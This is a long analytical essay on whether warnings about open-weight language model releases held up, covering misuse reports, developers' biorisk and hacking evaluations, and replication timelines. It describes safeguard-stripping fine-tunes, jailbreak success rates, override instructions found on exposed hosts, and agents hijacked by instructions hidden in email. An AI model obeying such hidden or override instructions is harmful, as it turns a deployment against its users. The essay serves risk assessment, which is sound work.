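CopyCop and ChatBIT came to light because the people behind them spoke or wrote in public. Two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, searched more systematically for computers that ran language models through Ollama and accepted requests from anyone on the internet. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 such computers in 130 countries over 293 days. Llama was the most common model family.

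The total is cumulative, and far fewer hosts were available at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Censys' *Ollama Drama* separately counted about 10,600 exposed copies of Ollama, 1,500 of which answered a test question.

The researchers also looked at system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave, because an exposed host is not necessarily malicious. In *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, Vicens reported for Reuters in January 2026 that the researchers could read these prompts for about a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of that quarter could enable harm, or about 19 of every 1,000 models overall. Nobody knows what the remaining prompts would have shown, so it would be wrong to apply the 7.5% to all 175,000 hosts.

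The potential harms included hacking, harassment, theft of personal data, fraud and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. At least 201 hosts used a standard set of instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. SentinelOne treats this number as a minimum because the researchers could detect only visible instructions. But finding these instructions does not show that anyone committed a crime, since someone might also use them for a legitimate purpose such as writing a novel.

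Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne compared the exposed hosts to an iceberg, and said people were using this capacity for many purposes, "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal". He may be right, but the scan cannot show how much use remains hidden. It would miss a careful criminal who kept his computer closed to strangers, and count a hobbyist who had chosen the wrong setting. SentinelOne also warned that criminals could use other people's exposed models to produce spam for free. That danger is plausible, but the scan measured the opportunity for such misuse, not how often it happened.

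### Fraud, malware and abuse imagery

In *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary for the British defence research institute RUSI, George Balston concluded that most documented criminal use of AI involves closed models. He wanted Britain to prepare before criminals began routinely using highly capable open models, which implies that he did not think they were doing so yet.

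One of his examples resembles the long, conversational frauds that Schneier and Raghavan, writing in 2023, expected language models to make cheaper. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams and to impersonate the police. But the fraudsters used a closed service, and they were an organised network rather than the lone person with a laptop whom Schneier and Raghavan had imagined.

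The record for hacking and malware is similar. Balston cites a June 2026 analysis in which Anthropic described growing use of its models to develop malware and steal passwords and data. Infosecurity Magazine's *First AI-Powered Ransomware* mentions an earlier case in which a criminal used Anthropic's model Claude to develop and distribute several kinds of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had also used Claude in an espionage campaign. The company blamed a group backed by the Chinese state, the kind of well-funded attacker that Solaiman and colleagues had expected to be able to build its own model.

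Skilled attackers sometimes choose closed models, even though the provider can watch them. They may want the most capable tool and be willing to lose some accounts. This weakens the assumption that criminals need open weights, although open weights could still let them do more harm.

The way people discover misuse also skews the comparison. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from October 2026, reports that Anthropic had found people using Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. Anthropic could find them partly because it ran the model itself. The published cases therefore don't show how much of the gap between closed and open models is real.

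In August 2025, the month gpt-oss was released, the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware that used the model. Researchers at New York University had made it to study the threat, but ESET at first assumed that criminals had written it. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, without clearly marking it as academic work. It did not function outside their laboratory. The OECD's AI incident entry, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), states that nobody had deployed it maliciously.

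Anyone who graded the warnings about gpt-oss on the day of ESET's announcement would have wrongly recorded a criminal case within a month of the release. The prototype shows what the model can do under laboratory conditions, but not that criminals were using it this way.

The evidence may have been changing by late October 2026. A few weeks earlier, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that there was little public evidence of harm from GLM-5.3, a capable Chinese open-weight model, more than a month after its release. Many serious software vulnerabilities were then disclosed, along with more reports of hacking. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but said he was "nervous about it". He did not trace the hacks to a particular open model. More disclosed vulnerabilities also don't necessarily mean more attacks, since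 defenders look for flaws to repair them.

There is less evidence that the predicted misuse by terrorists followed. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, still treats such an attack as a future event and makes nine predictions about how the first one might happen. The Middlebury team's experiment remains a warning about extremist propaganda rather than an early sign of an attack that later occurred.

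Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found evidence of added harm from sexual abuse imagery made with image generators such as Stable Diffusion, but GPT-2, LLaMA and the three later models produce text. The exposed-host scan found some instructions related to child sexual abuse material, though Vicens does not report how many there were or whether anyone had acted on them.

### The result of Narayanan and Kapoor's test

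Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use "in the next few months". Whether any appeared in that time depends on which reports count.

If the predictions are judged only by what happened with LLaMA, the sceptics did well. The ChatBIT paper appeared about 15 months after the leak and may not have involved LLaMA. CopyCop apparently used Llama 3, which Meta released openly in 2024. Neither case was the burst of spam and phishing that Ladish told people to prepare for in March 2023.

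If the forecasts are taken to cover language models in general, reports of misuse came quickly. By June 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley could cite people using ChatGPT for malware, phishing and fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for this kind of evidence, but it did not support the claim that releasing weights was the problem, because ChatGPT's weights had not been released.

The first reading is more useful for judging the leak, and on that reading the lack of reports was a reason to worry less, though not a strong one. Meta could not see what people did with the leaked files, and people can't tell from an email which model wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor had good grounds to doubt that misuse was exploding, because that would be hard to miss, but much weaker grounds to rule out a modest increase.

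### Grading the warnings

The table below counts a warning as right about the event if investigators have documented at least one malicious case of the kind it described, which is a low bar. "Not shown" means that the evidence is missing, not that the warning was wrong.

| Warning | Event | Size | Date | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019 | Right about later models; no strong evidence for GPT-2 | No forecast | No forecast | No forecast about GPT-2 alone |
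| Zelikman, 2019 | Not shown for GPT-2 | Not shown | No forecast | Not shown |
| Howard, February 2019 | Right about the technology | Not shown | Not shown that the release brought misuse forward | No forecast |
| Ladish, March 2023 | Right about language models; not shown for LLaMA | Not shown | Not shown; no visible wave in the first months | Not shown |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, June 2023 | Right about language models; not shown for the leaked LLaMA | No forecast | No forecast | Partly supported by CopyCop's use of a later Llama |

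OpenAI's forecast of misuse was more accurate than it first appears, because it warned about "systems like GPT-2" and not only about GPT-2. CopyCop publishes misleading news articles written by a language model, as OpenAI had imagined, but it did so several years later and with a much better model. Because the warning was so broad, it was of little help in deciding whether to publish GPT-2 itself. Its accuracy about the technology as a whole does not show that delaying GPT-2 prevented any harm.

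Zelikman warned more specifically about floods of varied fake comments. In early 2023, machine-written stories similarly overwhelmed the people reading submissions at a science fiction magazine. But the senders seem to have wanted to earn money rather than fake public support, and this happened more than three years after OpenAI published the full GPT-2.

Ladish, who gave the boldest warning, was right that personalised phishing would become easier. Axios reported in 2025 that chatbots were helping scammers write convincing messages. But he also implied that this would happen soon and because of the LLaMA leak, and there is little evidence for either. Some of the spam people received in 2023 may well have come from LLaMA, but his prediction of "loads" would require a very large amount.

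The misuse reported after the later releases also differed from the forecasts. Critics of Llama 3.1 feared that criminals or hostile states would strip the safeguards from a model near the frontier. CopyCop apparently did use a model without safeguards, but it had only 8 billion parameters and could run on an ordinary computer. Most of the concern had been about the 405-billion-parameter model. The best-known malware case involving gpt-oss came from a university.

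### What would settle the size

Almost everyone now accepts that some criminals use open models, so a few more examples would do little to settle how much harm these models have caused. To measure that harm, researchers would need samples of cases selected without regard to whether they involved AI.

When police seize computers from fraud groups, they could record whether the machines contain model weights, which model they belong to, and when the group began using it. Suppose police search the computers of 200 groups and find that 30 groups have open models. If 20 of those 30 were also doing the same work through a closed service, the open model was probably essential to no more than ten. Groups that get caught may be less careful than the rest, so the result would need correcting, but it would still be much better than counting news reports.

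Email providers could also take a random sample of phishing messages each month, including those their filters blocked, and use a detector to estimate how many a model had written. They would need to recheck the detector's error rates whenever criminals changed models. Providers and banks would also need to measure how many people lost money, because a model that doubles the number of phishing emails does little harm if filters stop the extra ones.

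Comparing fraud across languages might help to separate the effects of one release from those of another. If a new open model is the first to write good Swahili, and fraudsters use it, fraud in Swahili should rise after its release compared with fraud in languages that earlier models already handled well. The comparison would work only if no closed model had reached the same standard in Swahili at about the same time, since fraudsters could have used that instead.

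Researchers could set up decoy exposed hosts and record what strangers ask them to do. They could then count actual requests instead of guessing from instructions, though they would still miss criminals who run their own machines.

Social media companies have the most useful figures on influence operations. They could publish how many people saw each CopyCop story, and whether those people came to it through one of the websites or an influencer's post. If nearly everyone came through influencers, the articles Llama wrote would have added little to the audience, even if the network had published thousands of them.

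## Whether assurances of no added danger held

None of the developers claimed that a release would add no danger. Meta judged in 2024 that Llama 3 posed a low risk of making biological or chemical attacks more likely. OpenAI judged in 2025 that gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology with open models. DeepSeek appears to have given no assurance about R1.

Judging an assurance of no added danger means checking whether the test behind it was sound, whether the claim was true on the day of release, and whether it stayed true. A developer can reach a correct conclusion from a weak test, and a conclusion that was correct at release can become wrong a year later if people find better ways to use the model.

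### Meta's tests of Llama 3.1

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's tests. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta gave teams of two six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams could use only the internet. The rest could also use Llama 3, connected to web search, programming tools and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists then scored each plan for accuracy, detail and likelihood of success, among other things.

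The teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly better than the teams without it. Meta found the same for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models separately, and for biological and chemical attacks separately.

The study had a control group, which many studies of this subject lacked, and Meta gave the model useful tools instead of testing it alone. But Meta did not say how many teams took part or how far apart their scores were. "No significant difference" can mean that the model was no help, or that the study was too small to detect the help it gave. Meta wrote that a preliminary study had confirmed its sample was large enough, but did not say how large an effect that sample could detect. A study designed to detect a doubling of scores could easily miss an improvement of a fifth.

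To test whether its 405-billion-parameter model helped with hacking, Meta recruited 62 employees as volunteers, half of them experienced in attacking computer systems. Each attempted one challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and the model. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model.

Everyone used the model second, so practice could have raised their scores and made Llama look more useful than it was. The lack of improvement is therefore mildly reassuring. But if the second challenge was slightly harder, that could have hidden a real benefit. Meta could have dealt with both problems by having half of the volunteers use the model first.

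Meta also had the models attempt a simulated ransomware attack autonomously. They could map the network, but the 70-billion-parameter model failed to break in on all 20 of its runs, and the larger model failed on all 23. In a phishing test, a language model judged that the smaller model had succeeded in 24% of its attempts and the larger one in 14%. The intended victim was also a language model, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people would have been fooled.

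In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta concluded that Llama 3 did not appear to make cyberattacks significantly more successful than the open web did. Meta still advised companies hosting the model to add Llama Guard 3, a separate filter that can identify, log and block harmful requests, but someone running a private copy could leave it out.

### What outsiders found about Llama

The best-known contrary evidence comes from an experiment with an older model, Llama 2. Gopal and colleagues held a hackathon in which participants tried to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, without hiding their pretended malicious intent. Participants used two versions of the 70-billion-parameter model, the one Meta had published and one the researchers had fine-tuned to remove its safeguards. Meta's version usually refused to help, but the altered version gave some participants nearly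 all the key information they would have needed.

The study did not compare the model with a search engine. Critics also objected that when participants missed an important piece of information, the researchers asked the altered model for it themselves. A novice who didn't know what was missing could not have done that. The model also invented facts and references, which wasted participants' time. The researchers thought it could take someone through the easiest route in 30 minutes, but only if that person could recognise and ignore its mistakes, and someone who knew that much might not need much help.

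One of the researchers replied that they were mainly worried about future models and were quite unsure whether Llama 2 was more useful than Google. The hackathon showed that people could remove Llama's safeguards and get answers, but not that those answers made an attack more likely.

The same researcher suggested that a controlled study then under way at RAND, an American research institute, could help settle the question. RAND published its final results in 2024 and found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. That December, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about publicly available models when comparing them with internet access alone. It added that an attacker needs more than information.

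Meta's assurance in July 2024 therefore agreed with most of the published evidence, but outsiders could not check it against everything that governments and companies knew. The *International AI Safety Report* pointed out that researchers keep findings about attackers' technical difficulties confidential to prevent misuse, and that some tests are illegal.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND, challenged these assurances most directly. Brent and McKelvey asked Llama 3.1 405B and two closed models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They reported that all three gave accurate guidance, and concluded that models could already help a motivated person develop a biological weapon.

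Brent and McKelvey disagree with Meta partly about tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. If making a virus depends on such skills, written instructions will not help a novice much. In an earlier version of the paper, from June 2025, Brent and McKelvey argued that safety assessments exaggerate this obstacle. They cited a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011 without formal expertise, and scientists' efforts to write down how to construct viruses. They also thought standard tests overlook the help a model can give to people who already have some skill.

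The conversations show what Llama 3.1 could explain, but the study did not test whether a novice could use the explanations. The researchers chose the questions and judged the answers themselves, and nobody tried to carry out the instructions in a laboratory. They also did not compare the models with ordinary internet searches. Since the closed models gave accurate guidance too, the study is better evidence about the models of 2024 in general than about the release of Llama's weights. The open release still mattered in one respect, because Meta could not later block such conversations, as the developers of ChatGPT and Claude could.

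Results from a set of laboratory troubleshooting tests were less alarming. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B scored below human experts on all seven measures, including one on which it scored 12.0 and the experts scored 38.4. It also scored below the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on five of the seven. A larger model should usually know more, so something other than a lack of knowledge, such as refusals or badly formatted answers, may have lowered its scores.

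On this evidence, Meta's claim was probably true when it released Llama 3.1, at least for people with little scientific training. The evidence is weaker for skilled people, because the published study included nobody with more than moderate skill.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Wallace and colleagues thought developers of earlier open models, including Llama 3, had made a basic mistake by testing the version they were about to publish, because an attacker could change that version before using it. They therefore trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it and tested the result. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch.

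The researchers first trained the model until it refused almost no requests. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser while answering specialist questions, including some about laboratory instructions into which another model had inserted mistakes. For hacking, they trained a separate version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

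They compared the biology version with a version of o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model, with refusals removed, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528 (an update of R1), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | What it measured | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
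| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory instructions | Lower | Slightly higher than R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why a real experiment failed | Lower | Significantly higher than all three |

The biology version outperformed human experts on Gryphon Free Response but did worse than them at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. On four other tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with a browser.

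OpenAI argued that gpt-oss was below the level it calls "High" because the model was no more capable than o3, which OpenAI had already put below that level. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The argument holds if OpenAI was right about o3, but o3 was not far below the threshold.

The comparison with open models probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, and the others might also have improved with the same training. Without its browser, the published gpt-oss scored about the same as at least one other open model on most of the biology tests.

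The hacking version was less worrying. Training improved its results slightly on professional-level challenges, but by too little to rule out chance, and it never did better than o3. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, and no model completed any of them without hints. The model ran slow commands until it ran out of time, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches, problems that had little to do with computer security.

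The study also found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, even though OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and halved the amount of some other biology data. OpenAI had not reduced o4-mini's biology data in this way. Removing dangerous material may work well when a developer removes nearly all of it, but this lighter safeguard had no clear effect.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing what the best models could do. Quoting OpenAI as having found no added danger therefore overstates its claim. In a later version, for the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, they instead concluded that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". That conclusion goes further than the tests, which measured the model's abilities, because harm also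 depends on how many people try to misuse the model and whether anyone stops them.

OpenAI's testing was sounder than Meta's in one important way, because it included a determined attempt to remove the model's safeguards and add dangerous skills. Nobody had tried to make Meta's model more dangerous. But OpenAI's testing was weaker in that it measured only what the model could answer by itself, while Meta measured what people could plan with a model's help.

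### What METR reviewed

OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise its methods before the release. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was one of them and published an account of its review in October 2025.

METR saw an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and records of tests on o4-mini, which OpenAI had used to try out its method. These materials contained no results for gpt-oss. METR later read the published study to see what OpenAI had changed.

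It made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17. METR judged that eight had been fully carried out, including five of the six urgent ones, and that the other urgent one had been partly addressed.

The most useful change was to ProtocolQA. OpenAI's first version had overestimated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. o3 had already beaten the expert standard on OpenAI's other three biology tests, so a model that also beat it on ProtocolQA might have counted as High. OpenAI also followed METR's advice to train gpt-oss on tasks more like those in ProtocolQA, which made the attempt to find the model's limits more demanding.

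OpenAI only partly addressed one of METR's recommendations, which was to have clear criteria for calling a model High, such as which expert scores it would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close it came to OpenAI's threshold for High.

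OpenAI limited METR's review to suggestions that concerned catastrophic risks and that OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights or assess everything the model could do. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider someone with more resources than the imagined attacker. For example, a biology company might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research and publish the new weights, which someone else could then misuse.

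METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It reported that its conclusions had not changed, but that OpenAI had asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study. The review is good evidence that OpenAI took criticism of its methods seriously, but it does not amount to METR's approval of the release.

### A trial in a working laboratory

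Neither Meta nor OpenAI tested whether a language model helps people do practical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks representing the steps needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence, over 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in.

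Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference. The language model group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that a language model would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range extended from 0.74 times, a slight hindrance, to 2.62 times.

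The trial is better at ruling out a very large effect than a moderate one, because so few people in either group completed the central tasks. If language models had doubled the odds of completing them, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, but the work was much harder than they expected.

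The results partly support both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. In line with Brent and McKelvey's view, more than half of the people without a language model managed to grow cells, a task that was expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But very few people finished the central tasks, even with models that could explain the work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any one language model, perhaps because a video can show things that a written answer cannot. The models also made mistakes that novices did not catch, such as recommending the wrong DNA sequences and materials.

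Participants in the trial could use closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and later GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Nobody used Llama, gpt-oss or any other open-weight model, so the trial did not test the assurances directly.

The trial still offers some evidence about Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss. The models in the trial were about a year newer than Llama 3.1, so if they gave novices only modest help, Llama 3.1 probably gave no more than that. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored close to o3, which was one of the models in the trial, and this makes OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss more believable as it applies to novices working alone. The result does not extend to trained biologists, who would be better at spotting a model's mistakes, and Hong and colleagues warned against using it to estimate the worst case.

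The trial's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain any materials. This removed obstacles a real attacker would face, but also tasks a model might have helped with. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum funded the trial, and the Forum's members have an interest in reassuring results. The design limits that concern, because the researchers registered their main measure of success before the participants began work and an independent statistician carried out the random assignment.

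### DeepSeek-R1: a release without an assurance

In January 2025, DeepSeek made claims about R1's performance but none about its dangers that a later test could check. The most detailed government assessment came eight months later from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared R1, R1-0528 and a later DeepSeek model with four American models, including gpt-oss.

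CAISI tested the models with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights on its own machines instead of using the companies' services. The result should therefore apply to the files that anyone could download.

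The gap in safeguards matters for casual misuse, since a person needs only a jailbreak copied from the internet. It matters less for determined attackers, who can fine-tune either model to stop refusing. An American open model with strong safeguards might be only slightly harder for them to misuse than R1.

CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack AI agents built on the models. An agent that reads someone's email, for example, may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. A company that installed R1 in good faith could therefore be harmed, which is a separate risk from criminals using the model themselves.

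The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The differences CAISI measured are too large to dismiss because of that purpose, but they concern how easily people could manipulate the models. They do not show how much R1 would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, so they cannot replace the tests Meta and OpenAI ran.

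### How long an assurance lasts

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models it had fine-tuned from the gpt-oss models to sort content according to a written policy. Its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) applies the earlier worst-case results to them because OpenAI had not added any biological or cybersecurity data. That reasoning is reasonable for those two models, but it would not cover a version that someone else had trained on such data.

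Connecting an old model to better tools can also make it more useful without retraining. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss only a basic browser and a command line, and acknowledged that more elaborate software might have improved its results. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make far fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, one of the main weaknesses in their trial. No outside group appears to have published a repeat of OpenAI's worst-case test with the tools of 2026, so nobody can say with much confidence how dangerous a fine-tuned gpt-oss could be now.

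The models used for comparison have changed as well. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. In hacking it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released that February. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused CAISI's ten tasks that involved building working attacks from known software flaws.

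Kimi K3 came out a month later and did better still. American and British government testers gave both models a longer set of such tasks, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports scores of 32% for K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. The most serious result was running any code the model chose on the target. K3 did not achieve this in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models in the comparison did so in 20 on average. But K3 did complete a simulated attack on a network, whereas a year earlier neither gpt-oss nor o3 had completed any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. The improvement is clear, though it can't be measured exactly because the networks were different.

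These newer models have probably reduced the marginal risk of Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss, even if the total risk has grown. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

It is not clear whether any open model has reached that level in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but did not check whether the answers were correct. Some closed models are now so capable that their developers are unwilling to offer the kind of assurance OpenAI gave for gpt-oss. According to *BioTIER* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, and OpenAI classes GPT-5.5 as High in biology. Google still placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its own critical level.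 If an open model matched Opus 4.8 in biology, its developer could no longer point to o3 as a reassuring comparison, and withdrawing its assurance would not take the released model out of circulation.

A repeat of the laboratory trial could settle much of what remains in dispute about novices. It would need one group with only the internet, one with a leading closed model, and one with an open-weight model that researchers had fine-tuned as OpenAI did. Each group would need roughly 300 to 400 people, four or five times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from the 6.6% success rate in the first trial. Researchers could use fewer people if they measured how far participants got instead of whether they finished. They would also have to repeat the trial as models improved, because a result from 2025 is weak evidence about a model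 released in 2027.

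## Whether withholding a model bought time

The time OpenAI gained by withholding GPT-2 depends on how soon people could download a comparable model from somebody else. They could do so after about six months, three months before OpenAI released the model it had withheld. For GPT-3, a much larger successor that OpenAI offered only as a service, a comparable download took about two years to appear.

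### What counts as a replication

People use "replication" to mean several different things. Some groups follow a developer's paper to build a model of the same design on similar data. Others train a model on an existing model's answers, which is much cheaper. Others match a model's performance, perhaps with a design of their own.

The best measure of how long withholding a model delays misuse is the time until another model performs as well, since a spammer cares only about performance. Copying the recipe is a weaker measure because the resulting model can be much worse. Training a model on the original's answers is little evidence of what would have happened if the developer had kept the original private, because it requires access to the original.

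### The copies of GPT-2

The first close equivalent was Grover, which generated fake news stories. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI began it in April 2019 and finished in late May, according to Shevlane's Oxford thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with the people involved. The researchers trained it on news articles with their headlines and web addresses, so a user could supply a headline and get a matching story. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people.

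The team published its training code and smaller versions but held back the largest generator until September. In the meantime, it sent the weights to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, checked these requests by searching for the sender's name online, a check that was unlikely to stop a determined impostor.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody changed his mind. He had never used this type of model before. Leahy (2019), in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google gave him the main computing for free, which he later valued at about $43,000.

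Leahy had copied GPT-2's method, but his model did not perform as well. The usual measure is perplexity, which is how uncertain a model's predictions of the next word are. A perplexity of 20 means that the predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely words. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored about 19 and Leahy's model about 44. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but he had to guess some of the training settings that OpenAI's paper left out. He came to doubt that his model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which was already public, though he thought the faults would be easy to fix.

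Leahy decided not to publish the model, for reasons he said did not depend on how good it was. OpenAI's policy chief, Jack Clark, called him and described how propagandists might use GPT-2, but Leahy still leaned towards release. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that AI developers should get used to taking their time before releasing more dangerous systems. This argument convinced Leahy at once.

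The Brown University students published OpenGPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released its 774M version. Gokaslan and colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most of the texts they tested. Shevlane describes the results as generally a little worse than the full GPT-2's and better than the 774M version's. The students had therefore published most of what OpenAI was still withholding.

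The students' figure of $50,000 covers a single training run. The whole project used about $500,000 of free computing from Google because they trained ten versions, and the first turned out to be the best. Aaron Gokaslan thought somebody willing to wait more than a month could train one for under $10,000.

In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters and was easier to steer than GPT-2. A user could ask for text in the style of a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories, for example.

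Many other groups also limited what they released. OpenAI wrote on 20 August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but that nobody had yet published a full-size model. It did not name the groups or say how well their models worked. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 limited their releases to match OpenAI's schedule. AI21 thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated but followed OpenAI's lead out of respect for colleagues who had considered the matter carefully. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters and published only the code.

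This restraint was real, but one group publishing its model was enough to end the delay. If seven groups can each build a model, and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 79%.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven months. OpenGPT-2, a near equivalent that anyone could download, came out just over six months after the announcement and eleven weeks before OpenAI released the full model. Writing for OpenAI, Solaiman and colleagues said that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could replicate the results. A senior OpenAI employee also told Shevlane that the other models had contributed to the decision to publish.

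### LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1

Meta's restrictions on LLaMA failed after a week, but later projects suggest they could have kept a model comparable to the 7-billion-parameter version from the public for a few months. Meta had described LLaMA's training data, which came from public sources. In April 2023 the company Together and several partners followed that description to build and publish RedPajama, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, two researchers at Berkeley, used it to train OpenLLaMA from scratch. They finished a 7-billion-parameter version in June, less than four months after Meta's announcement, and reported that it performed about as well as Meta's on most tests.

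Their largest version had 13 billion parameters, so they did not replace LLaMA's most capable size. Meta published the stronger Llama 2 in July. If it would have done so without the leak, the leak gave the public a model of LLaMA's quality less than five months early. (People also built many models directly from the leaked weights, but those do not show how soon anyone would have managed without them.)

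DeepSeek published R1's weights on the first day, so any time it would have bought by withholding them is hypothetical. Within days, TinyZero, a Berkeley project, applied R1's training method to a small model for about $30. The model learned to solve a number puzzle, which showed that the method worked but did not produce a rival to R1. In January 2025, Hugging Face began Open-R1, a project to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had not released. Its first step was to train smaller models on R1's answers.

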